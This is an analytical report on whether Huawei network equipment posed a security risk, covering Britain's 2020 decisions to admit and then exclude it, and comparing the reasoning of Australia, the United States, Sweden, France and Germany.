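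The committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could check the equipment and influence its design. Foreign customers had no such control. The Banbury centre gave Huawei's British customers more insight into their equipment than most of Crypto AG's customers had, but much less than a government can get from a supplier on its own soil.

The NSA also broke into Huawei. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describe a programme called Shotgiant, in which the agency read the email of Huawei employees, including Ren Zhengfei, and looked for links to the Chinese military. The best-documented plan to turn Huawei's equipment against its users was also part of this American programme. The NSA looked for ways to exploit Huawei's products in networks in Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran, Kenya and Pakistan.

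Huawei cites Shotgiant as a determined search that found no evidence against the company. This argument deserves some weight, because the United States later had strong reasons to publish a damaging email. But the NSA would have been reluctant to reveal what it could read, and an employee secretly working for Chinese intelligence would probably not have told Ren.

Chinese hackers have also broken into telephone networks without a Chinese supplier's help. In late 2024 the American government confirmed that Salt Typhoon, a group working for China, had got into several US telephone companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted some people's communications and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. American officials had accused Huawei of having this kind of access. Most of the equipment that investigators identified came from Cisco, an American company. Cisco's researchers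 reported in February 2025 that the intruders had usually logged in with stolen passwords, and in one case had probably exploited a flaw that Cisco had corrected in 2018. In August 2025 the United States and its allies also listed flaws in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, two other American firms.

Salt Typhoon is much better established than any allegation against Huawei, and nobody suggests that these suppliers helped the hackers. It supports the NCSC's view that China had easier ways into a network than a backdoor. A Chinese supplier could still have been harmful, because a supplier's technicians may already have the kind of access that the hackers had to steal.

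### Remote access to inverters and buses

By 2025 people were asking the same questions about other Chinese equipment, including solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form the electricity grid uses. Manufacturers often update inverters over the internet. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American specialists had taken some Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices, including cellular radios, not listed in the product documents. Its sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers or say how many inverters were affected. An undocumented radio could let someone bypass an owner's firewall, but nobody showed that anyone had used one this way.

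Reuters also reported that in November 2024 somebody in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The motive seems to have been commercial, but the incident shows that remote shutdown of customers' equipment does happen, even without a war.

Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, drove two electric buses into a mine in 2025 to test them away from outside signals. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, could reach that bus's software through a mobile connection, including the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus. The other bus, made by the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates remotely. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused its access, and Yutong said it used the data only for maintenance and improvement. Ruter's evidence of remote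 access came from examining the bus, which makes it better evidence than an official's assurance that secret intelligence exists.

### What the lack of proof supports

The lack of public proof might mean that nobody ever misused Huawei's equipment, that nobody noticed, or that those who noticed kept quiet. Governments and companies had strong reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the Australian evidence could have exposed informants. Capgemini warned KPN that its mobile business might not survive if customers learned that the Chinese government could monitor their numbers. In the Crypto AG case, the Swiss intelligence service hid what it knew from its own minister.

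Secrecy cannot fully explain the lack of public proof, however. From 2018 to 2020 the United States was pressing its allies to give up cheap equipment, and convincing proof would have helped a great deal. It shared its intelligence on the police interfaces with allies including Britain and Germany in late 2019, according to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*. Britain still admitted Huawei to parts of its 5G networks in January 2020. The secret evidence was therefore probably inconclusive, or concerned what Huawei could do rather than what it had done. Rogers said that the allies' intelligence services had all reached the same conclusion, but their governments did not agree on what to do about it.

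A backdoor in all of Huawei's products is fairly unlikely, partly because so many people could have found it. Huawei says it has worked with more than 500 operators in 170 countries. Many of those operators, the inspectors in Banbury and several hostile intelligence services would have had a chance to discover it. Crypto AG kept its secret for a long time, but it sold closed machines to customers who mostly could not examine them. A few brief operations through maintenance staff, like the one alleged in Australia, would be much harder to detect, and the public record does not show whether there were a few or none.

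The serious allegations against Huawei all concern eavesdropping or copying data, not shutting down a customer's network. But the fear of a wartime shutdown never depended on a past incident. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government barred Huawei from Australia's 5G networks in 2018, wrote in a memoir passage quoted by Bloomberg that his government had found a loaded gun, not a smoking one, and he described the ban as a precaution.

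## Why did Britain admit Huawei in January 2020 and exclude it in July?

On 28 January 2020, the British government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of each operator's 5G and full-fibre networks. On 14 July, it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. Between the two decisions, the United States had cut Huawei off from the technology it needed to make its chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it might never be able to check the products Huawei would make without that technology. Britain had no public proof of spying, and the Centre's published reasons included no new finding of misconduct.

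### The January rules

The UK government began reviewing the supply of telecoms equipment in October 2018. It published most of its conclusions in July 2019 but put off deciding about individual suppliers because of recent American action against Huawei. That month, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee told the culture secretary in a letter that there were no technical grounds for excluding Huawei completely. Theresa May, then prime minister, had already made a similar unofficial ruling. Some observers wondered whether her successor, Boris Johnson, would be tougher, but the January 2020 decision appeared to uphold hers, according to ISPreview's *Huawei You GO! UK Green Lights Firm for non-Core Telecoms Kit* (2020).

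The new rules applied to any high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier that the government judged to pose a heightened security risk. In its advice to operators, the NCSC listed what it takes into account:

- the supplier's share of British networks and of networks elsewhere
- the quality and openness of its engineering and security work
- its past behaviour
- its resilience, including whether it can keep supplying its customers
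- its home state's influence over it, that state's ability to carry out cyber attacks, and any laws that could force the supplier to act against British law.

The NCSC gave five reasons for putting Huawei in this group. The company already had a large share of the British market, Chinese law could compel it to act against Britain, and the Chinese state carried out cyber attacks on British interests. The other two were the American sanctions and the poor engineering that the Banbury centre had found. Past behaviour was one of the criteria, but none of the five reasons was that Huawei had misused its equipment.

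The NCSC told the Defence Committee that it had assumed, since Huawei entered the British market in 2003, that the Chinese state would compel the company to hide malicious functions in its products. *The Security of 5G* records that the NCSC had seen no specific evidence of this in Britain. The NCSC assumed that a rogue employee or an outside hacker might do the same at any supplier, but Huawei was the only supplier it assumed might itself be hostile. The January rules were therefore meant to limit the harm that a hostile supplier could do, and more years without an incident would not have been a reason to relax them.

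High-risk vendors had to stay out of the network core, management and monitoring systems, and the equipment used for police wiretaps. They also had to stay out of government networks, safety-related systems in other critical infrastructure, and radio access near certain secret sites. The number and types of devices connecting to nearby masts could alone reveal sensitive information about such a site. An operator could use only one high-risk vendor in a network, so it could not combine Huawei with ZTE, another Chinese company that the government considered high-risk.

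The American and Australian governments thought that 5G had made it impossible to separate the core from the rest of the network. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, accepted that the boundary was less clear but said his agency could still identify the sensitive functions, according to Technology Decisions' *Huawei cleared to provide equipment for UK 5G*. The NCSC's advice named more than 20 of them in 5G alone. The ban applied to those functions wherever they ran, so moving one closer to the customer would not have let Huawei supply it. This was a good safeguard against Huawei gradually taking over the core, but a weaker one against a shutdown, because a supplier that could switch off the masts could cut off phone users without touching the core.

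### Why 35%?

The cap limited how much of each operator's network Huawei could shut down. In full fibre, Huawei could serve at most 35% of the homes and businesses that a network reached. In 5G, it could supply at most 35% of the base station sites and carry at most 35% of the traffic. Without the traffic limit, an operator could have concentrated Huawei's equipment on its busiest masts.

The government later set out the arithmetic in the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*. In its example, an operator has 20,000 large masts and has upgraded 6,000 of them to 5G. Huawei equipment may then be on at most

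0.35 × 6,000 = 2,100

of the upgraded masts. The other 14,000 do not count. If the operator's 5G users send and receive 10 petabytes of data in a year (10 million gigabytes), at most 3.5 petabytes may pass through Huawei's equipment. A phone can use a 4G station and a 5G station at once, and if Huawei supplied either of them, all of that phone's data counts towards the limit.

The NCSC told the Defence Committee that the 35% cap was a judgement rather than a scientific calculation. Two witnesses pointed out that the figure was close to Huawei's existing market share. The cap therefore stopped Huawei from growing but let it roughly keep its national share. Operators that relied on Huawei more heavily, such as BT, had three years to cut back.

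The NCSC was trying to keep Britain from depending too much on Huawei, a supplier it distrusted. But excluding Huawei would have left only Nokia and Ericsson for radio access, and a serious fault in one company's products could then have disrupted phones across the country. James Sullivan, who led cyber research at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, told the committee that banning Huawei at that point could have increased the overall risk. These arguments justify a limit between zero and 50%, but they don't show that 35% was better than 25%. Under the 35% limit, a hostile Huawei could still have shut down up to 35% of a network's 5G sites.

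Raab, the foreign secretary, argued for accepting some risk in his *2020 Statement on UK Telecommunications*, delivered to the Commons on 28 January. He said that networks depend on suppliers all over the world, so "some limited measure of vulnerability is almost inevitable", and the government should concentrate on containing the damage. The NCSC thought that the restrictions and the Banbury centre's inspections were enough to contain it, and told the Defence Committee that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely. But it also warned in January that further American sanctions could change its assessment, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

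### What the American rule changed

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed companies. The NCSC explained in July 2020 why this had done only limited damage. In most cases the restrictions covered a foreign-made product only if more than 25% of it was American, and Huawei concluded that many of its components fell below that threshold. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, which gave it time to redesign its products, often replacing American chips with ones designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. By December 2019 the Banbury centre had begun to examine the redesigned products, and the NCSC expected to cope with the changes.

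On 15 May 2020 the United States went much further by amending its direct product rule. Any chip factory in the world whose equipment came from controlled American technology now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had helped to design. It no longer mattered how much of the chip was American. The rule also covered chips that Huawei had already designed with American software, so the company could not keep ordering those. The three leading makers of chip design software all had ties to the United States. The NCSC saw no way for a supplier to make a Huawei-designed chip without breaking the rule.

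Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's chief executive, told the Defence Committee that his agency had immediately regarded the rule as "potentially a material change in the facts". Nine days after the American announcement, the British government said it would review its January decision.

### Why the NCSC could no longer offer assurance

The amended rule affected the inspectors as well as the products. The Banbury centre belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List, so the rule appeared to stop Huawei from sending the centre some of its equipment, designs and binaries. The NCSC said that while this lasted, its strategy for managing the risk from Huawei was "not viable". The centre's move into a separate company that November solved this part of the problem.

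It was harder to see how the centre could assess what Huawei would send it. The NCSC considered four things that might happen next:

1. Huawei could ignore the American rule. The company said it would not, and Britain would not have accepted it. The United States might also have responded with an order that stopped Huawei from supporting equipment already in use.
2. Huawei could redesign its products around general-purpose chips from other companies. For the most important components this would be a major engineering task, and after what the centre had found, the NCSC did not trust Huawei to do it safely. The United States could also easily extend the rule to cover these chips.
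3. Huawei or a partner could make chips without American technology. They would first have to create new design software and factory equipment, which would normally take decades.
4. The United States could relax its sanctions, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

The NCSC's prediction about the second of these soon proved right, because the United States tightened the rule again on 17 August.

In the third case, Huawei would have built its products with "unknown and untested tools" developed in a hurry. The NCSC thought it highly likely that quality problems would increase and become harder to fix. The centre would have to examine the tools as well as the products, although it was already short of staff. The NCSC said that even with enough staff, the centre might be unable to gain confidence in equipment made this way.

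As in Thompson's compiler attack, inspectors who read only a product's design would miss anything the tools had added. Until 2020, Huawei designed its chips with established software and had them made by manufacturers the Defence Committee called reputable. The inspectors could rely to some extent on the software companies and manufacturers, which had no obvious reason to help Huawei deceive them. The American rule removed this independent support and also gave the centre more to check.

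A shortage of equipment was a separate problem. The NCSC expected the sanctions to disrupt Huawei's supplies within three to 12 months, but Huawei offered to set aside enough stock to supply two British operators for five years. The NCSC said supply problems did not directly affect its strategy for managing the security risk. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* put more weight on supply, describing the advice as essentially about whether Huawei could still function as a supplier. It agreed that the NCSC had not changed its view of China's intentions.

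The reasoning is convincing, but it was a forecast. Huawei had not yet made the new 5G products, so the NCSC could not have tested them. Huawei complained in 2022 that the government had still shown no evidence that the sanctions had made its products less reliable, and the government claimed only that the sanctions "may have" done so. The decision makes sense if a distrusted supplier has to be open to inspection before anyone uses its products. If the government had needed proof of a fault before acting, operators would have had to install the equipment first.

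### What Huawei could keep

The NCSC still supported some Huawei equipment. It would continue to manage the risks from equipment that operators had already installed and from any remaining stock that Huawei had not altered because of the new rule. It also made a temporary exception for new fibre access equipment, although the sanctions affected that too.

The exception depended on how many other suppliers there were. Without Huawei, the number of major suppliers would fall from three to two in mobile access equipment, and from two to only Nokia in fibre access. Openreach, BT's fixed-network subsidiary, had recently chosen the American company ADTRAN as a third supplier, but ADTRAN would need time to expand. The NCSC said that in almost any other circumstance it would have advised against new Huawei equipment in both kinds of network, but it judged that depending on Nokia alone for fibre access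 would be more dangerous.

Concentrating the Banbury centre's work on fibre products also gave the inspectors a better chance of coping with the new tools. The NCSC warned operators that the inspectors might still fail, which would delay the operators' building plans. The government expected operators to stop buying Huawei's fibre equipment within two years.

The NCSC also considered removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's fixed and mobile networks. It concluded that the dangers of doing this quickly "far outweighed" the risk of keeping it. Operators would have had to replace a large part of the national network while the sanctions were making all telecoms supplies less certain. They would also have had almost no capacity left to strengthen their defences against other cyber attacks, which the NCSC considered the most significant threat.

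The NCSC was stricter about Huawei's managed services. Only a few British operators used them, but a further American sanction could have ended the service at short notice. The NCSC wanted operators to be ready to switch to another company immediately, and it advised the government to ban Huawei from this work by law. It also recommended that Britain build up its own ability to maintain Huawei's equipment, in case Huawei could no longer help.

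### Did political pressure decide it?

Many people did not believe that the decision was mainly technical. On the day of the announcement, Meyer (2020) wrote in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment* that the government had "finally given in to pressure" from the United States and many Conservative MPs. In *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020), a trade journalist found "a mixture of rigour and improvisation" in the advice and saw no apparent reason for the change except the American sanctions.

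Britain came under heavy pressure from both the United States and China. In February 2020, 42 American lawmakers urged two Commons committees to help reverse the January decision. Senator Tom Cotton told the Defence Committee that Huawei's presence in 5G could affect the sharing of the most sensitive intelligence. British officials replied that secret data travelled over separate, encrypted networks and that Huawei's equipment made no difference to it. The Defence Committee also found that China had used both open and covert threats to keep Huawei in British networks.

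China was also imposing new security laws on Hong Kong at the time. In his *2020 Statement on Huawei*, the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told MPs that Britain had responded robustly to those laws, but said the Huawei decision was about the security of the telecoms network. He also said the ministers and officials who met that morning had taken account of "wider geostrategic considerations". The public record does not show how much Hong Kong influenced them, though the new laws may have made them more willing to accept the costs of a ban.

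One half of the July decision, the ban on new purchases, followed the NCSC's advice closely. It covered 5G equipment, which the sanctions had made harder to check, but allowed fibre equipment for a time because there were too few alternatives. Ministers would have had less reason to make that exception if they had mainly wanted to please Washington. They had also resisted American pressure in January, when the NCSC still thought it could manage the risk.

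The order to remove all of Huawei's equipment from 5G by 2027 is harder to explain in this way. The NCSC was still willing to manage the risks from installed 5G equipment, and in its published advice it did not ask operators to remove all of it. Dowden told the Commons that the government had set a timetable because MPs had "sought a commitment" to remove Huawei from 5G altogether. The government's press release nonetheless presented the purchase ban and the removal together as a response to new technical advice.

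Two years later the government gave technical reasons for the 2027 deadline. It expected that after that date there would no longer be enough good spare parts from before the sanctions, that 5G would matter more to the country, and that operators would have more reliable suppliers to choose from. These are sensible reasons for a deadline, but they don't explain why ministers committed to one in July 2020.

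American pressure had its greatest effect through the sanctions. Washington had failed to persuade the NCSC that Huawei was too dangerous to use, but it could change how Huawei made its products. The NCSC also expected the United States to keep tightening its rules until they worked. British experts could therefore give honest technical advice that came close to what the American government had wanted.

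The Defence Committee reached a similar view in October 2020. It concluded that the government's decision was correct and had been made because of the technical effects of the sanctions, so it evidently did not think that ministers had simply given in to their allies. It also criticised ministers for not starting to remove Huawei earlier, since the dispute could have damaged Britain's alliances.

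The committee's evidence had weaknesses. RNZ (2020) reported that some of the witnesses were long-standing critics of Huawei and that none of the company's executives testified, though it sent a written submission. The committee said there was "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party. It based this on the company's ownership, its state subsidies and its apparent willingness to support Chinese intelligence, but did not identify a case in which Huawei had turned its equipment in Britain against users.

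The government's later account is also consistent with this. In October 2022, the UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* gave essentially the same five reasons for treating Huawei as a threat that the NCSC had given in 2020. The government said that together these risks were much greater than those from other suppliers. Most of them already existed in January 2020, when the NCSC thought that inspection and a cap could contain them. The main technical change by July was that inspection might no longer work.

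### From advice to law

None of this was legally binding in 2020, so the NCSC could only advise operators, and good security cost them money. Tech Monitor reported Levy as saying that operators that followed the agency's advice had put themselves "at a commercial disadvantage", which he called unsustainable. An operator that limited its use of Huawei might have to compete with one that did not.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave the culture secretary the power to issue a designation notice, which names a supplier as a risk to national security, and a designated vendor direction, which limits an operator's use of that supplier's products and services. The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) describes its consultation with Huawei and 35 operators in early 2022. Huawei denied that it was a security risk, and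 argued that its products received more scrutiny than anyone else's and that excluding it would leave Britain too dependent on the remaining suppliers. The government rejected these objections and sent directions to all 35 operators, including some that did not use Huawei but might have started to.

The directions came into force on 14 October 2022. They turned the decisions of January and July 2020 into a series of deadlines:

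| Deadline | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | Stop using Huawei 5G equipment bought after 2020, stop installing more except for maintenance, and end Huawei's managed services |
| 28 January 2023 | Stop using Huawei equipment in mobile access that could serve people at secret sites |
| 31 July 2023 | Keep Huawei to 35% of 5G access |
| 31 October 2023 | Keep Huawei to 35% of full-fibre access |
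| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from core functions |
| 31 December 2025 | Remove Huawei's high-capacity transmission equipment from the core |
| 31 December 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G completely |

Donelan (2022), by then the culture secretary, had postponed two of the interim deadlines because the original ones might have caused network failures. The directions set no date for removing Huawei from fibre networks. Operators could keep fibre equipment affected by the sanctions that they had already installed, but could not install any more.

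Some operators told the government they could not work out which of their equipment the sanctions had affected, and the NCSC agreed to help. Another respondent objected that banning equipment bought after 2020 amounted to taking property retrospectively. The government answered that the cutoff date kept sanctions-affected equipment out of 5G, and that the Act allowed it to make rules about earlier purchases.

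The directions also addressed some of the weaknesses that the Banbury centre and the Dutch operator KPN had exposed. From April 2023 an operator could use Huawei's remaining equipment only after an evaluation, and only if it reasonably considered the equipment about as secure as other suppliers' products. The same applied to updates, apart from emergency fixes. Huawei's staff could access a network remotely only while the operator's own specialists watched in real time, and in most cases they had to connect from within the United Kingdom.

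The requirement to match other suppliers' security was hard to apply because the centre had never examined their products. The government still expected to rely on the centre for these evaluations. If the centre could no longer do them, the government expected to make each operator responsible for checking its own Huawei equipment.

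## On what grounds did other governments exclude Huawei or keep it?

Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, almost two years before Britain ordered the company's removal. Until then, Australia had relied on a compromise much like Britain's. It kept Huawei out of its National Broadband Network in 2012 and out of the core of its 4G networks, but let operators use Huawei's 4G radio equipment, as The Strategist's *Weighing the risks in building a 5G network* explains. Australian officials decided this compromise would not work for 5G. Other governments' later decisions ranged from an immediate ban to permits lasting several years, and they based these decisions much more on China's power over Huawei than on anything found in its equipment.

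### Australia's test

Ministers announced the policy in the Australian Government's *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (2018), which named neither Huawei nor China. Operators had a new legal duty to protect their networks from unauthorised access and interference. The ministers warned that an operator might fail in this duty if it used suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. Extrajudicial directions are orders a government gives without going through the courts.

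Under this test, a supplier's past conduct and the quality of its software do not matter. The ministers' one technical claim was that the government had found no combination of security controls that would reduce the risk enough. That finding concerns the limits of defence against any hostile supplier, including one with excellent products.

The finding came from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ. Simeon Gilding, a former official there, described the work in The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020). He was on a team that tried to design protections against a state that could direct a 5G supplier. The team wrote pages of measures, "but we failed". It also asked what the agency itself could do as an attacker if it had powers over a supplier like those in China's 2017 intelligence law. The team concluded that the agency could do a great deal without anyone knowing,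 and could plausibly deny everything if somebody found out. By then the victims would have spent too many billions to turn back.

Gilding argued that the hardest part of hacking a network is getting into it. An outsider usually has to find a flaw, and often a chain of them. A supplier's engineers need access all over a 5G network to maintain it, so a state that can command the supplier can get in with almost no effort. He worried about the power of the Chinese state, and said he had no concerns about the company itself or the quality of its products.

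Burgess (2018), in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*, confirmed that the agency's intelligence and offensive specialists had led this assessment. Their involvement is useful because people who break into networks for a living know what defenders tend to miss. But the agency has not published the measures it tried, so outsiders cannot judge how hard it looked or how much risk would have remained. The Australians also wanted confidence that a hostile service could not get in at all, which was a higher standard than that of Britain's NCSC, which tried to limit the damage a hostile Huawei could do.

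### Does 5G merge the core with the edge?

The two agencies also disagreed about engineering. In older networks, the core was physically and logically separate from the edge (the radios and other equipment that connect customers to the core), so operators could confine a distrusted supplier to the edge. Because 5G moves some core functions closer to the customer, the Australian ministers expected the distinction to "disappear over time". Burgess said that the distinction "collapses" and that a threat anywhere in the network would therefore threaten all of it. He advised excluding high-risk suppliers completely.

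Ian Levy of the NCSC replied that "geography matters in 5G". According to Computerworld, he thought British and Australian engineers could share the same technical understanding and still reach different conclusions, because they would lay out their networks differently. Gilding said he struggled to understand this argument. He thought 5G could deliver its promised speed and savings only if any function could run wherever it was most efficient, whatever the country's size.

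In a report that Huawei commissioned, the analyst firm Ovum sided with Britain on this point. It described the radio network as a "pipe" that carries signals between the phone and the core, which still checks users' identities and manages encryption. A security gateway between the radio network and the core encrypts the traffic. Ovum expected the separation to last because it was built into the 5G standards and let operators buy the core and the radio equipment from different companies. Huawei had an interest in this conclusion, but others without that interest agreed. The chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said its witnesses unanimously expected the distinction to survive, and RUSI's *5G Cyber Security* also found that core and edge functions remained technically distinct. The American government took Australia's side. Robert Strayer, the State Department's senior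 official for cyber policy, said his government "strongly" disagreed with countries that thought they could confine untrusted suppliers to the edge, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.'s Strayer criticizes UK's Huawei approach*.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. When an MP put the Australian view to Dominic Raab in January 2020, the foreign secretary answered that the core was "certainly at present" tangible enough to identify, in an exchange reproduced on Richard Drax's website. Gilding was describing mature 5G, and conceded that many operators had so far only added new radios to the edge of their networks. In May 2025 the Australian government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) still described the distinction between core and edge as "disappearing over time". The change was still under way seven years after the ban, which suggests that "collapses" was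 too strong a word in 2018. Britain banned Huawei from sensitive functions wherever they ran, which already allowed for gradual change.

The core-edge dispute matters most for spying and for attacks that spread through a network. It matters much less for a shutdown through the radios, a danger that Gilding said 4G networks already faced. RUSI's *Huawei, Not All the Way* answered that the failure of one antenna usually affects only a small area. This is true of accidents, but a malicious supplier could disable thousands of antennas at once. Gilding saw Britain's 35% cap as an admission that security controls might not remove the risk, and the NCSC would probably have agreed.

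If the radios are dangerous on their own, Australia's older policy of allowing Huawei into 4G radio was risky too. The government limited its 2018 guidance to 5G on the grounds that far more would depend on 5G, including power, water and transport. In 2025 it advised 4G operators to consider following the guidance as well.

### Two American decisions

In the best-known of its several measures against Huawei, the United States cited alleged sanctions violations rather than the safety of the company's network equipment. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. The bureau gave the example of a 13-count criminal indictment that accused Huawei of supplying American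 goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence and of deceiving the officials who enforced the sanctions. Huawei pleaded not guilty.

Unlike Australia's decision, the Entity List decision was based on allegations about past conduct, namely that Huawei had broken sanctions. If true, these allegations would be relevant to Huawei's honesty. They would not show that it had tampered with a customer's network or that it had ties to a government, since a company without such ties could also break sanctions for profit.

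On 30 June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, designated Huawei a threat to national security. Operators could no longer use money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises services in places such as rural areas, to buy or maintain Huawei products, though they could still buy them with their own money. In November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new Huawei telecoms equipment for sale in the United States.

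The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) gives three grounds for designating Huawei a national security threat. The first is that Huawei is "highly susceptible" to Chinese coercion, through the intelligence law or informal pressure such as control of its subsidies. The second is that Congress, other American agencies, allied governments and some operators had reached similar conclusions. The third is that Huawei's equipment had known security flaws.

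The first ground matters most. The second adds less than it appears to, because many of these bodies relied on the same intelligence or on one another's decisions. Only the third depends on examining products, and flaws like those found at Banbury reveal little about whether a supplier is loyal. The FCC also cited evidence from former employees that Huawei had provided network services to what was believed to be an elite cyber-warfare unit of the Chinese army. This would show that Huawei had a sensitive customer, but not that it helped that customer attack others.

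Huawei objected that the FCC had ignored its experts on Chinese law, singled it out arbitrarily and given in to pressure from Congress. The FCC replied that public information was enough to justify the designation, although it had also reviewed supporting classified material. Huawei asked the full commission to review the decision, and the FCC refused in December 2020.

### Sweden, France and Germany

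Sweden made its decision while preparing to auction radio frequencies. A law in force since January 2020 required that their use not harm national security, and the telecoms regulator consulted the armed forces and the security service. On 20 October 2020 the regulator barred winning bidders from installing new Huawei or ZTE equipment for central functions in these bands, and told them to remove any they already had by 1 January 2025. The security service called China one of the greatest threats to Sweden and pointed to the Chinese state's influence over private companies. The Swedish decision therefore resembles Australia's, although Sweden named the companies.

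Huawei challenged the conditions in court, which delayed the auction until January 2021. A Stockholm administrative court rejected its case that June, reasoning that only the security service and the armed forces had a full picture of the threats to Sweden. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2022. The judges had a good reason to defer to the agencies, but a company can hardly rebut an assessment without seeing the intelligence behind it. Huawei also began international arbitration against Sweden in 2022.

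France avoided a general ban. Under a law of August 2019, an operator needs the prime minister's permission to use each type of advanced radio equipment in a given area, and a permit lasts at most eight years. The prime minister may consider how secure the equipment is, how the operator will deploy it, and whether the operator or its suppliers are open to interference by a state outside the European Union. This combines a technical test with a political one. In practice, Huawei often received shorter permits than its rivals. In July 2020 the head of the French cyber security agency said he was encouraging operators that did not use Huawei not to start. Bouygues Telecom, which used Huawei for about half of its mobile network, said it would have to remove 3,000 Huawei antennas by 2028.

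The French approach gave operators time to use up equipment they had already paid for. It also let the government exclude Huawei gradually without announcing it, which probably did less harm to relations with China. But operators had to plan their networks without knowing whether they could renew their permits. Bouygues and its competitor SFR challenged the law, and the Constitutional Council upheld it in February 2021.

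Germany at first gave more weight to technical checks. A 2021 law required critical components to be certified and their manufacturers to declare that they were trustworthy. It also allowed the interior ministry to prohibit a component after considering whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer. For three years the ministry used this power to review Huawei but not to exclude it. In July 2024 it announced that Germany's three main mobile operators had agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' critical management software in the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029.

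Under these agreements, Huawei's antennas can stay on their masts while software from another company controls them. This should make it harder for Huawei to issue commands to the whole network at once. But the antennas still run Huawei's software, which needs updates, so some danger remains. Chancellor Friedrich Merz was stricter in November 2025, saying that Germany would allow no Chinese components in its future 6G networks.

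The decisions compare as follows:

| Government | Decision | Supplier's legal and political position | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2018 | Exclusion from 5G | Decisive | No adequate defence against a hostile supplier |
| United States, Entity List, 2019 | Limits on sales to Huawei | Secondary to alleged sanctions offences | None about network equipment |
| United States, FCC, 2020 | No federal subsidy for Huawei equipment | Main ground | Known flaws, as a supporting ground |
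| Sweden, 2020 | Exclusion from new 5G frequencies | Decisive | Little published |
| France, from 2019 | Permits of up to eight years | One of several criteria | Security of the equipment, as another criterion |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | Removal in stages | Grounds for prohibition | Certification of components |

None of these governments published proof of sabotage or spying. When technical evidence played a part, it mostly concerned ordinary flaws or the difficulty of defending a network against its own supplier.

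### Is it unfair to exclude a supplier because of its origin?

Huawei's Australian subsidiary called the 2018 ban "unfair" and denied that Beijing controlled it, DW reported. The Chinese government accused Australia of using excuses to take "discriminatory measures" and urged it to give up its "political biases", according to TechCentral. Their complaint has some merit. A company cannot choose which state has power over it, so a test based on that power leaves it almost no way to clear its name, even if it improves its code or replaces a dishonest manager.

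ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argues in *5G and National Security* that such reviews assess foreign governments and their hold over suppliers more than the suppliers themselves. It compares Huawei's position with that of American internet companies after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, when customers abroad distrusted those companies because of what the NSA could obtain from them, regardless of what the companies wanted.

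The Australian government maintains that its test treats all countries alike. In its 2025 guidance, it lists no suppliers or countries and asks operators to look for possible extrajudicial direction anywhere in a product's supply chain. Applied consistently, the test would also catch some Western companies. Crypto AG, which the CIA secretly controlled, would have failed it. But a buyer may reasonably distinguish between an order that a court can review and one that nobody can refuse. A buyer may also care more about orders from a likely adversary than from an ally.

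Fairness to the supplier also matters less here than in a criminal trial, because a government that refuses to buy from Huawei takes away business but does not convict it of anything. The government can reasonably require less proof, particularly when wrongly trusting the supplier could leave the country without a phone network in a war. Governments still owe the company an accurate account of their reasons. Presenting a judgment about the Chinese state as a finding about Huawei's conduct would be unfair even if the exclusion were justified.

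Some critics suspected that security was a cover for protectionism. They had some grounds in Europe, where Fortune (2020) reported that the EU was proposing possible anti-dumping duties and stricter screening of foreign investment alongside its security advice. The FCC also mentioned reports of Huawei's "vast subsidies" when it first designated the company. But protectionism does not explain Australia's decision well, since Australia had no large maker of radio equipment to protect. Sweden did have one, Ericsson, but even its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, publicly criticised the Swedish ban on Huawei. Ericsson later lost much of its share of the Chinese market.

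Exclusion can still harm consumers by reducing competition. Gilding mentioned a study commissioned by Huawei, in which Oxford Economics estimated that Australia would lose up to $12 billion in output by 2035. He knew of no independent estimate and argued that a proper one would include the cost of protecting a network against a distrusted supplier and the risk of higher prices if that supplier drove out its rivals.

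Many operators wanted certification instead of bans. In February 2019 the GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide, called for a common European system of security testing that would apply equally to every manufacturer. Such a system might also have caught faults in other companies' products like those found in Banbury. But certification cannot resolve the Australian objection, because a certificate does not cover later updates, and Gilding warned that an operator could be "one update away from being owned", or controlled by an attacker. Certification and exclusion deal with different risks, so Germany was sensible to provide for both.

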